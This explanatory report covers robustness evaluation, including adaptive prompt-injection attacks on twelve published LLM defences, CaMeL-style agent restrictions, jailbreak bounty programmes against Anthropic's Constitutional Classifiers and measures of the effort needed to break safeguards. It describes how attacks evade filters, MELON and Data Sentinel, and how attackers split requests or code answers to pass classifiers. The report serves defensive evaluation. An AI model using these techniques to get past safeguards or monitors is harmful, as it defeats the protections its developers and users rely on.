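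An attack's original code can perform worse than another version. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the designers' version of an attack scored 39.1% when the change to each colour value was limited, while another library's version, which used a different loss, scored 97%. Some programs crashed, and one fooled the classifiers on only 38% of images even with no limit on the change. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) urge practitioners in a later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, to check attack code before trusting its results. A simple check is to attack an undefended classifier first, since its accuracy should fall to about zero.

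No attack in AttackBench scored 100%, which is a good reason to combine several. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined attacks that look for the smallest successful change to each image. A tester can use the sizes of these changes to work out the robust accuracy at any limit ε, because an image survives if its smallest successful change is larger than ε.

Scionis and colleagues compared their combinations of attacks with AutoAttack on 13 models that they had not used to build the combinations. With a limit on the overall length of the change, their combinations were at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models, and measured accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. With the more common limit on each colour value, AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average. These differences are small compared with the failures of 2017 to 2020, but the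 comparison covers only models that gradient attacks can test fairly. All the attacks in the new combinations use gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that the combinations can't be used to judge a defence that masks gradients.

The choice of ε affected the results more. When Scionis and colleagues varied the limit on the overall length of the change, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking. A buyer who compares two models at a single value of ε may therefore choose the wrong one for attackers who make larger or smaller changes.

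RobustBench publishes its main rankings at a single limit. It restricts which models it accepts because some designs are known to defeat standard attacks. It also welcomes results from adaptive attacks. In late 2020, its best CIFAR-10 model classified 91.10% of ordinary images correctly and 65.87% under attack with a limit of 8/255, which allows changes that a person would barely notice. An ordinary model fell from 94.78% to zero. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at the same limit on 20 CIFAR-10 models, many of them from RobustBench, and the best two classified 67.8% of 1,000 test images correctly. They tested only a selection, so the leaderboard's 2026 record may be higher.

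### Certified guarantees

Someone may later find a better attack, but a certified guarantee means that no attack within its stated limit can succeed. Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. If a classifier labels 60% of images correctly under the best known attack, and 40% of images are certified to keep their correct labels, its robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%.

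Randomised smoothing provides certificates even for large networks, and Talluri credits the result to Cohen and colleagues. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for each number in the image. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. If p is above one half, the system's answer stays the same for every change δ whose length, √(Σδᵢ²), is less than

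R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The two-class form of the bound used here treats all the other labels as a single competing label with probability 1 − p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R ≈ 0.64.

The proof works because moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies with the winning label can't fall far. In the worst case it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, a change of length 0.3 leaves at least 75% of the copies with the winning label. A change of length 0.64 could reduce that share to 50%, and another label could win.

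Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the system estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. If all of 1,000 copies get the same label, the observed share is 1 and the formula gives an infinite radius, which cannot be right. The system therefore uses a lower confidence bound, a value that the true p exceeds with high probability. At 99.9% confidence, 1,000 matching labels out of 1,000 support only p ≥ 0.993 and a radius of about 1.23. If 900 of the 1,000 match, the bound is about 0.87, and using it instead of the observed share reduces the radius from 0.64 to about 0.56. Each certificate then has at most a 0.1% chance of being based on an overestimate of p.

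The certified changes can be smaller than those in a typical attack test. On a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker who spreads a change of length 0.64 evenly can alter each number by only about 3/255. A limit of 8/255 per number allows a total length of up to 1.74, so this certificate doesn't show whether the classifier withstands every change within that limit. Designers can add more noise, which gives a larger radius for the same p, but noisier images are harder to classify, so p usually falls. In 2020 Croce and Hein judged that certified methods could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the permitted changes were large.

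A certificate shows only that the answer is stable, and a stable answer can still be wrong. It does not cover a sticker or a rotation that changes the image by more than R, and poisoned training data needs a different kind of certificate. It applies only to the system that adds noise and takes a vote. That may mean running the network thousands of times per image, but a company that drops the vote to save time loses the guarantee.

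The software that produces certificates can also contain bugs. Talluri describes a benchmark that found bugs in three established verifiers, which are programs that try to prove a network robust. Testers should therefore attack certified systems too, because an adversarial example inside the certified radius would probably mean that the verifier has a bug.

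## Attacking language-model defences with methods adapted to them

Testers of language models have no attack program as dependable as PGD is for image classifiers. Text is made of discrete tokens, so an attacker cannot change a sentence by an arbitrarily small amount, and replacing one word can change a model's behaviour unpredictably. Many researchers have therefore tested their defences against a fixed set of jailbreaks and prompt injections that worked on earlier models. Others have briefly run a general attack program without tuning it to the defence.

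Nasr and colleagues released *The Attacker Moves Second* in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

### The loop behind an adaptive attack

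All the attacks in the study repeat four steps:

1. Propose one or more candidate texts.
2. Score each candidate by running it against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Update whatever produces the next candidates.

Scoring the attempts needs the most care. Suppose a tester wants the company's email assistant to send out a marked secret. In one attempt, the filter blocks the attack text. In another, the text gets through but the model ignores it. In a third, the assistant drafts the email but doesn't send it. All three attempts fail, but the third comes closest to success, so it should score highest. Nasr and colleagues note that if the score recorded only success or failure, the loop would be little better than a random search.

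The loop takes four forms, depending on who or what writes the candidates. One form, the gradient attack, needs white-box access. A language model turns each fragment of text into a list of numbers, and the attack program computes which changes to those numbers would make the forbidden output more likely. It must then replace the result with the nearest real fragments, which makes the method brittle. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and used them against only one defence.

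In the reinforcement-learning attack, a second language model writes the candidates. It receives the defended system's reply and a score, analyses both and tries again, making five attempts per session. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each target, and the program used the scores to adjust the attacking model's weights to make it better at writing successful texts. Against one defence, the attacker made no progress at first, but partway through training it found a few texts that partly worked and then improved them quickly.

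The search attack keeps a pool of earlier attempts and does not change the attacking model's weights. It shows some of these attempts to a language model, along with the system's responses, and asks for eight improved versions. A separate model rates each new version from 1 to 10. The pool keeps the best attempts of several different kinds so that the search does not settle on one idea too early. For each target, the search stopped after 800 queries if it had not succeeded.

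In the fourth form, people write the attacks by hand. More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They wrote texts, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised the texts in response. A successful text earned 5,000 points minus its length, which gave people a reason to keep refining an attack that already worked.

Programs sometimes raised their scores without achieving anything. In one test, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which exploited a general tendency of language models rather than a weakness in the defence. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

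### Results for the twelve defences

The researchers tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent handles messages, calendars, travel bookings and the like while an attacker plants instructions in the material it reads. They used 80 pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's task. The search succeeded on a pair if any text it produced made the agent carry out the attacker's task, so the success rates are per pair rather than per text.

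The table gives results for seven of these defences protecting Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text | 28% | 99% | 75% |
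| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request | 0% | 89% | 58% |

Two prompting defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, change only the text that the model receives. Nasr and colleagues report success rates as low as 1% for static attacks and above 95% for adaptive ones, but both figures depend on the model. The 1% comes from using Spotlighting on a model already trained against prompt injections, and the adaptive search then succeeded on 99% of the same tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded on 47% of tasks against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching.

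Both defences are designed to make the user's task stand out, on the assumption that an injection distracts the model from it. Many successful attacks presented the harmful action as something the agent had to do before it could finish the task, and reminding the model of its task does not help against that. A third prompting defence, RPO, uses a program to find a prompt that blocks jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning defeated it 98% of the time and a gradient attack 96% of the time. The program had tuned the prompt on a particular set of attacks, and the prompt did not protect against new ones.

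**Training.** The designers of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's static attacks. The adaptive search reached 96%. Reinforcement learning also succeeded in every test of StruQ, another defence against injections, and of Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks. In most attempts, the attacking text was written to look like an instruction from the system's operator. These defences train a model on attacks produced by fixed rules or fairly weak programs, so it learns to resist attacks like those. Adversarial training has worked better for image classifiers when the program searches for new attacks against the current model throughout training, as in the method of Mądry and colleagues.

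**Filters.** With Gemini 2.5 Pro, attack success rates were near or above 90% for three of the four filters and 71% for PIGuard. Many of the successful texts read like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many real notes. The filters already interfered with ordinary work, and Protect AI's cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either. An attacker can search for an input that fools both the model and the detector, a weakness Carlini and Wagner also found in detectors for images.

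**Hidden checks.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, the text probably contains instructions. Its designers reported that it missed almost no attacks, but attacks developed with reinforcement learning got past it in every case. One successful attack redefined the user's task but kept the same form of answer, and Nasr and colleagues say this could be very hard to detect.

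MELON runs the agent normally and then again with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the incoming text must have caused it. Once the attacker knew this design, the search found instructions that took effect only in the normal run, which raised the attack's success rate on one model from 76% to 95%.

### Why the figures do not rank the defences

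PIGuard's adaptive rate of 71% is the lowest in the table, but this does not make it the best choice, because it also blocked nearly half of the ordinary work that the agent could otherwise do. The 71% is also only what one search achieved with 800 queries, and a better attack could raise it, as happened repeatedly with image defences.

Nasr and colleagues say that their results are not necessarily comparable across defences. They followed each defence's original test where they could, so the tasks and definitions of success differ, and they picked whichever attack seemed most likely to work. Even on the same benchmark, some differences in success rates are hard to explain by the defence alone. The search succeeded on 75% of tasks against GPT-5 Mini with no defence and on 81% with Protect AI's filter in place, although a filter should not make the model easier to attack. The researchers left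 out some tasks when they tested that filter, and they report that separate runs of the search can give quite different results.

The contest figures are even less suitable for a ranking. Against one model, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. These rates come from a single pair of tasks and depend on who took part and how often each person submitted.

As a group, however, people did better than the search. On 29 combinations of model, defence and task that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every one. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The group's 100% therefore reflects the variety of ideas among hundreds of people, and a company that hires one expert would probably not match it. The search had only one run per combination and might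 have done better with several.

### Objections to the study

Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed attackers a lot of computing power, to test the defences and not the attacker's budget. One complaint is that they allowed too much, but most of the searches were short. Against the defences in the table, the median successful search needed between 14 and 46 queries, whereas GCG, the older attack program, sends 256,000. Even with GPT-5 Mini, the median was 110 or less for every defence. The complaint has more force against reinforcement learning, which requires training a model. It also applies to the researchers' belief that a larger budget would produce high success rates against GPT-5 Mini, because they did not test that.

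The feedback is a more serious concern. When the search attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score and the decision on whether to flag the text. A stranger who emails a company's assistant would normally see neither. Nasr and colleagues reply that a tester should assume the attacker knows the system, and that people beat every challenge in the contest with limited information. In the strictest test of the filters, contestants still produced 123 successful injections, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, which a stranger usually can't. The study is therefore good evidence about attackers who can practise on a copy, which is easy when the filter's weights are public, but it is a poor guide to how often a casual attacker would succeed.

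Filters still have some value. Nasr and colleagues write that they are easy to install and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and PIGuard cut the success rate of the fixed template from 30% to zero. The twelve defences did not include Constitutional Classifiers, the AI company Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks.

### How much the attacker gains by learning

The search had better texts and many more attempts than the fixed template, so the comparison does not show how much of its success came from adapting. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured this directly in a benchmark for the ICML conference. The benchmark has 21 scenarios, including one in which a model drafts replies to support tickets and must not reveal a referral code. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds.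 The attacker could see the earlier rounds, while the defender started afresh each time.

In the first round, the attackers beat Opus and GPT-5.4 in none of their contests and Gemini in 1.0%. Within 15 rounds, the rates rose to 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0%.) The rates were still rising at the fifteenth round, when the researchers stopped to save computing power.

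More attempts alone did not explain the increase. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, with a limit of 15 attempts, attackers won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and none when they could not. In another experiment, the attack success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the defender could also see the earlier rounds. A test that resets the conversation after every attempt may therefore overstate the risk to a product that retains each user's history, but it is appropriate for modelling an attacker who can keep opening new conversations.

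Jain and colleagues then replayed the attacking texts from 62 successful contests. Against the model they had originally beaten, 67.2% of the replays succeeded, but against the other two models only 11.8% did. This helps explain why static test sets give such low rates. They contain attacks developed against other models, and a model can resist those but still be vulnerable to attacks developed against it.

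An overall rate can also hide quite different weaknesses. In a larger follow-up, attackers got a protected password or similar secret out of Opus in 30 of 60 contests but out of Gemini in only 3. Gemini accepted a forged instruction to change a paper's review score in 26 of 60, and Opus never did. The researchers added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, this reduced the attack success rate from 40.7% to 25.9%. It stopped every attack in the two scenarios that relied on forged authority but had no effect on the theft of secrets.

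Skilled people might achieve higher rates than these, because the attacking models sometimes refuse to write an attack. The defenders also had no real tools, so the benchmark measures what they would write or decide, but not what a working agent would do.

### Limiting what the agent can do

The defences described so far try to stop a model from believing or obeying a hostile text. Another approach is to assume that some hostile texts will succeed and restrict what the agent can do afterwards. The best-known example is CaMeL, which uses two language models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a planning model that writes a short program fixing the agent's steps, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted material but cannot change those steps. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), the planning model sees only the user's request, and the system checks where each piece of data came from before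 every use of a tool.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send Anna the minutes of a meeting. The planning model writes a program that finds the minutes, looks up Anna's address and sends the email. A hidden instruction in the minutes to forward the whole mailbox has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the model that reads the minutes can't add one.

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their study because, in most of their scenarios, the agent's plan does not depend on the untrusted text, so the attack was certain to fail. They suggest testing these designs on tasks where the text does affect the agent's next step. They also warn that such defences suit a limited range of tasks and noticeably reduce an agent's usefulness. For instance, an assistant cannot plan in advance for a request to "do whatever Anna's email asks". *Can CaMeLs Talk?*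 describes the loss of usefulness on AgentDojo as comparatively modest, but *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than prompts or filters.

An attacker who can't change the program may still change the data in it. If the assistant looks up Anna's address in a document that outsiders can edit, an attacker can enter a false address and receive the minutes. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL against such attacks, which succeeded 23.1% of the time under its normal security rules. None succeeded under stricter rules that also track indirect influence, such as when an email's content determines whether the program sends a message but doesn't appear in that message. The researchers caution that complete rules are much harder to write for real workplaces.

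The same experiment included 935 ordinary injected instructions. These succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against any defence, and 0.2% of the time when GPT-5.2 had no defence beyond its existing training. The attacks came from an existing collection, so the low rates are little evidence of how well the defences would work against an attacker who adapts to them.

CaMeL has several relatives. *CARI* (2026) lists FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity, which label data and restrict where it can go, Progent, which limits an agent's permission to use tools, and IsolateGPT, which keeps untrusted extensions apart from one another. Researchers have tested some newer designs more severely:

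- *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) ran adaptive attacks against CoDA, which holds an agent to a policy for each task. None succeeded when the researchers supplied the correct policies. When a language model chose the policies, attackers succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios and in none of the other three groups.
- *Bounded Agents* (2026) assumed that the attacker already controlled the model and tested only the layer that approves its actions. No attempt to send out private data succeeded, but 18 other attacks did, in a test of 609 combinations of tasks.

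Testers who assume the model is compromised don't need to find the text that would fool it, so a weak search can't make the defence look strong. The result then depends on whether the rules cover every harmful action, and people can check and improve those rules one by one.

Connecting several agents can undo the protection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes an attacker who plants instructions in a database. The agent that reads the database and the agent that coordinates the work both treat them as untrusted. But when the coordinating agent passes them to an email agent as part of a request, the email agent treats them as coming from the user. Testing each agent separately would miss this.

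### What developers report for current models

AI developers now publish some results for prompt injection in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, uses a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan with 1,804 attacks that people wrote in public contests, across 37 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Among other companies' models, the lowest success rate within 15 attempts was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, while the public versions of the other models may have included some.

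Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models, so the test is demanding. But the test set is static, and nobody rewrites an attack after seeing how Fable 5.1 responds. Anthropic reports results only for models that the contests did not target, because models that people attacked directly usually do worse. This makes the comparison between models fair, but it doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would do if several hundred people attacked it directly.

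The attack success rate for the earlier Claude Opus 5 rose considerably when the test changed. In July 2026, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) put the rate within 15 attempts at 2.0%. By September it was 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the set it reports. In the later test, Anthropic's misuse filters could also send some requests to an older model, though this did not appear to weaken Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test.

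The success rate also depends on what the agent is doing. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools. The gap was much wider for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. VentureBeat reported that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With the safeguards on, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

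Anthropic's products add two further layers, one that scans incoming material for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with both layers on, while the success rate without them was 3.7%. The scanner is a filter, and an attacker who can practise against it may find a way past, as happened with the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested. The second layer checks the action itself, so the attacker would also need a harmful action that looks safe.

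## Measuring how much effort it takes to break a safeguard

A filter that someone will eventually get past can still be worth having if getting past it takes months. Testers therefore measure how much effort it takes to break a safeguard. They can measure it in several units, and the same safeguard can look strong in one and weak in another.

### Units of effort

Expert hours are useful because most attackers give up after a certain amount of work. However, the number of hours depends heavily on who the experts are, and testers often have to rely on people's own estimates. Queries are easier to count because the provider logs them, but a carefully planned attempt counts the same as a random variation generated by a program. Money can cover labour, computing and access in one figure, if the tester includes all three. Banned accounts matter when a provider looks for abuse, since the attacker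 must replace every account that the provider closes.

Developers also report computing time. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, each a single strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a domain. This figure measures how hard the defender looked. To estimate an attacker's effort, you would also need to know how many jailbreaks the search found and how soon.

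### How a bounty programme works

In a bounty programme, a company pays outsiders to break a safeguard and explain how they did it. Anthropic has run several for its Constitutional Classifiers, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules.

The organisers first choose target questions. Anthropic used eight related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and asked participants for a single strategy that would produce detailed answers to all of them. Someone building a weapon would need many answers, so a strategy that works on only one question is much less dangerous.

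The organisers then need to tell useful answers from vague ones. At Anthropic, a model without safeguards answers each question, and language models use its answers to write a rubric, a list of key details. A participant's answer passes if it scores at least half as high as the unprotected model's. If the unprotected model's answer contains 20 of the key details, for example, the participant's must contain at least ten. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it passes on more than five of the eight questions.

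Automated graders make mistakes. In a public test in February 2025, Anthropic's grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of the submissions for one question. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result if the grader had run again. That share is small, but one error on the last question could change the headline result because so few people reach it. Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had stopped just short of it.

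Payment influences what people look for. Anthropic's rewards rose with the number of questions answered, with a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the programme. The company later paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones, which gave participants a reason to keep working on a partial success. The size of the prize also limits how much work people will do. For someone who values their time at $150 an hour, a $15,000 prize covers 100 hours, and only if they succeed. A well-funded criminal group could pay for far more work.

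Participants in the later programmes also received practice questions with their rubrics, which improved the quality of submissions. They had to document how they developed each attack and estimate how long it took. Anthropic excluded users from its query counts if the classifiers had refused 5% or less of their requests, because they might have been using the free access for something else. Including them would have made the safeguard look harder to break than it was.

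### The 2025 classifiers

Anthropic trains these classifiers from a constitution, a written list of the content it allows and forbids. Claude uses the list to write many sample prompts and answers, some in other languages or in the style of known jailbreaks, and the classifiers learn from the samples. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the model's answer.

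Anthropic tested a prototype by offering a bounty of up to $15,000. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all ten target questions. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. An updated version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and increased the computing power needed by 23.7%.

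Anthropic opened the updated version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the test. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

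The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those users found.

### The exchange classifier and the cascade

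Further testing showed that attackers could exploit the split between the two classifiers. Some attackers scattered pieces of a forbidden request through a long and otherwise harmless prompt. Others got the model to answer in coded language, which looked harmless to a classifier that checked only the answer. These disguises can also make the answers worse. Two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

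Anthropic responded with the exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt as the model writes. This lets it recognise coded language that makes sense only in light of the request. It cost about 50% more to run than the earlier pair of classifiers, because a larger model had to read every answer.

A two-stage cascade reduces the compute needed. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. In Anthropic's version, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one and passes on about 10% of traffic. If the large one uses 3 units per exchange, screening takes 1 unit and the second stage adds an average of 0.3, for a total of 1.3 instead of 3. Newer models and better engineering reduced compute further, and the whole system used 5.4 times less than the single exchange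 classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything itself, but an attack it misses never reaches the second.

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of values that the protected model already computes while writing its answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open-weight model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per fragment of text, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second-stage classifier, and the system then combines their scores.

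The table compares the four systems. It gives computing cost relative to the first system, which was Anthropic's later implementation of the 2025 design.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Reported time to find them | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 27 hours on average for the four that worked on all eight questions | 0.073% | 100 |
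| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 100 hours for the one that worked on all eight | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 33 hours on average | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 30 hours | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Participants found one vulnerability per 53,000 queries in the first system and one per 198,000 in the last. The saving in computation is clear, but the gain in security is less certain, partly because participants found so few vulnerabilities that the rates could differ by chance. The systems also protected different models, and before testing the last two, Anthropic replaced four of the bounty's eight questions, raised the top prize and supplied practice material. The larger prize and practice material should have helped the attackers, but lower rewards for partial successes may have discouraged some reports.

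Participants attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours in total and found only one high-risk vulnerability, which did not work on all eight questions. The person who found it needed 30 hours, which is a better guide than the total to how long a skilled attacker would need.

A bounty also tests a safeguard only against the people who join. No participant found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

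### Monitoring across many requests

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attack used about 660,000 queries and cost about $330 against Anthropic's classifiers, and used about 800,000 queries and cost about $210 against OpenAI's.

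Money alone understates the effort needed to break the two defences, which look very weak by that measure. The institute had spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled people with smaller budgets. The institute also used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it says repeated flags would probably have got ordinary accounts closed.

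Banning accounts could make the attack more expensive. Suppose a provider closes an account after 100 flags, and its classifier flags half of the 660,000 queries. The attacker would need 3,300 accounts. At $5 each, these would cost $16,500, or 50 times the reported $330.

The UK AI Security Institute therefore recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests. A classifier that considers each request separately gives an attacker the same chance on every attempt, however many earlier ones it flagged. A monitor that adds up flags can detect repeated attempts before one succeeds, and it can tolerate occasional false alarms. At the final classifier's refusal rate of 0.05%, a typical customer who sends 1,000 requests will probably trigger it at most once, so an account with 100 flags stands out. Some honest customers, such as chemistry teachers, will still trigger it often, and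 a determined attacker will spread the work over many accounts. The provider therefore needs people to review unusual accounts and a way to link accounts run by the same person.

OpenAI says that its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, make better use of context across conversations, and that it treats higher-risk accounts differently. Such monitoring requires the provider to see the traffic, which it normally doesn't when a model runs on the customer's own device.

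### Expert hours for different models

The best-known comparison of expert effort is in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The institute's testers looked for universal jailbreaks on biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The jailbreaks were similarly effective, getting the models to comply with 98% and 89% of requests, respectively.

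The comparison covers only two models, in one of the most heavily defended domains. The testers broke the first with an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time its inventor spent developing it. They had to develop a new attack for the second, so part of the difference may reflect which attacks people had already published. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. It measured whether the models complied, but did not check whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, calls time to break a model "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025).

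Other results in the same report vary nearly as much between models of the same period. Testers took 30 minutes to jailbreak one company's model for biological requests and five hours for another's. On a single model, they needed five hours for biological requests but 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. Jailbreaking an open-weight model took 20 minutes. The institute found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and attributes the improvements mainly to companies' work on defences. It also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

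As of late November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute listed no newer comparison of this kind among its red team's posts, but it had reported how long it took to break individual models' safeguards. According to The Decoder, it took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. When the institute tested Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, SC Media reports, its testers took a few hours to develop a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, they had extended it to malicious actions with several steps, but not to entire long tasks. The institute warned against comparing these times with its other results, because it had little time for testing and had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

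### Disagreements about what counts as a break

The time it takes to break a safeguard means little if people disagree about what counts as a break. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that shortly after Fable 5's release, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

A second dispute began when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests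 as a safety margin, and it argues that the Amazon technique only got requests of this kind past them. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.

Anthropic has since proposed a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to attackers' existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily attackers can turn it into a working attack and how easily they can obtain it. The last two scores separate the effort of using a jailbreak from the effort of finding one. A public technique gets the full score for being easy to obtain, while one that requires months of specialist work gets zero. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest overall rating, however easy it is to find or use. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found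 no evidence of a jailbreak for Fable 5.1 at the highest severity level, critical.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured effort in dollars. The researchers, who work with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, built a toolkit of 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. They tested 1,000 random combinations of these techniques and 500 put together by experts. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains.

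In July 2026, finding a universal jailbreak with random combinations cost an average of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that finding one this way, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000.

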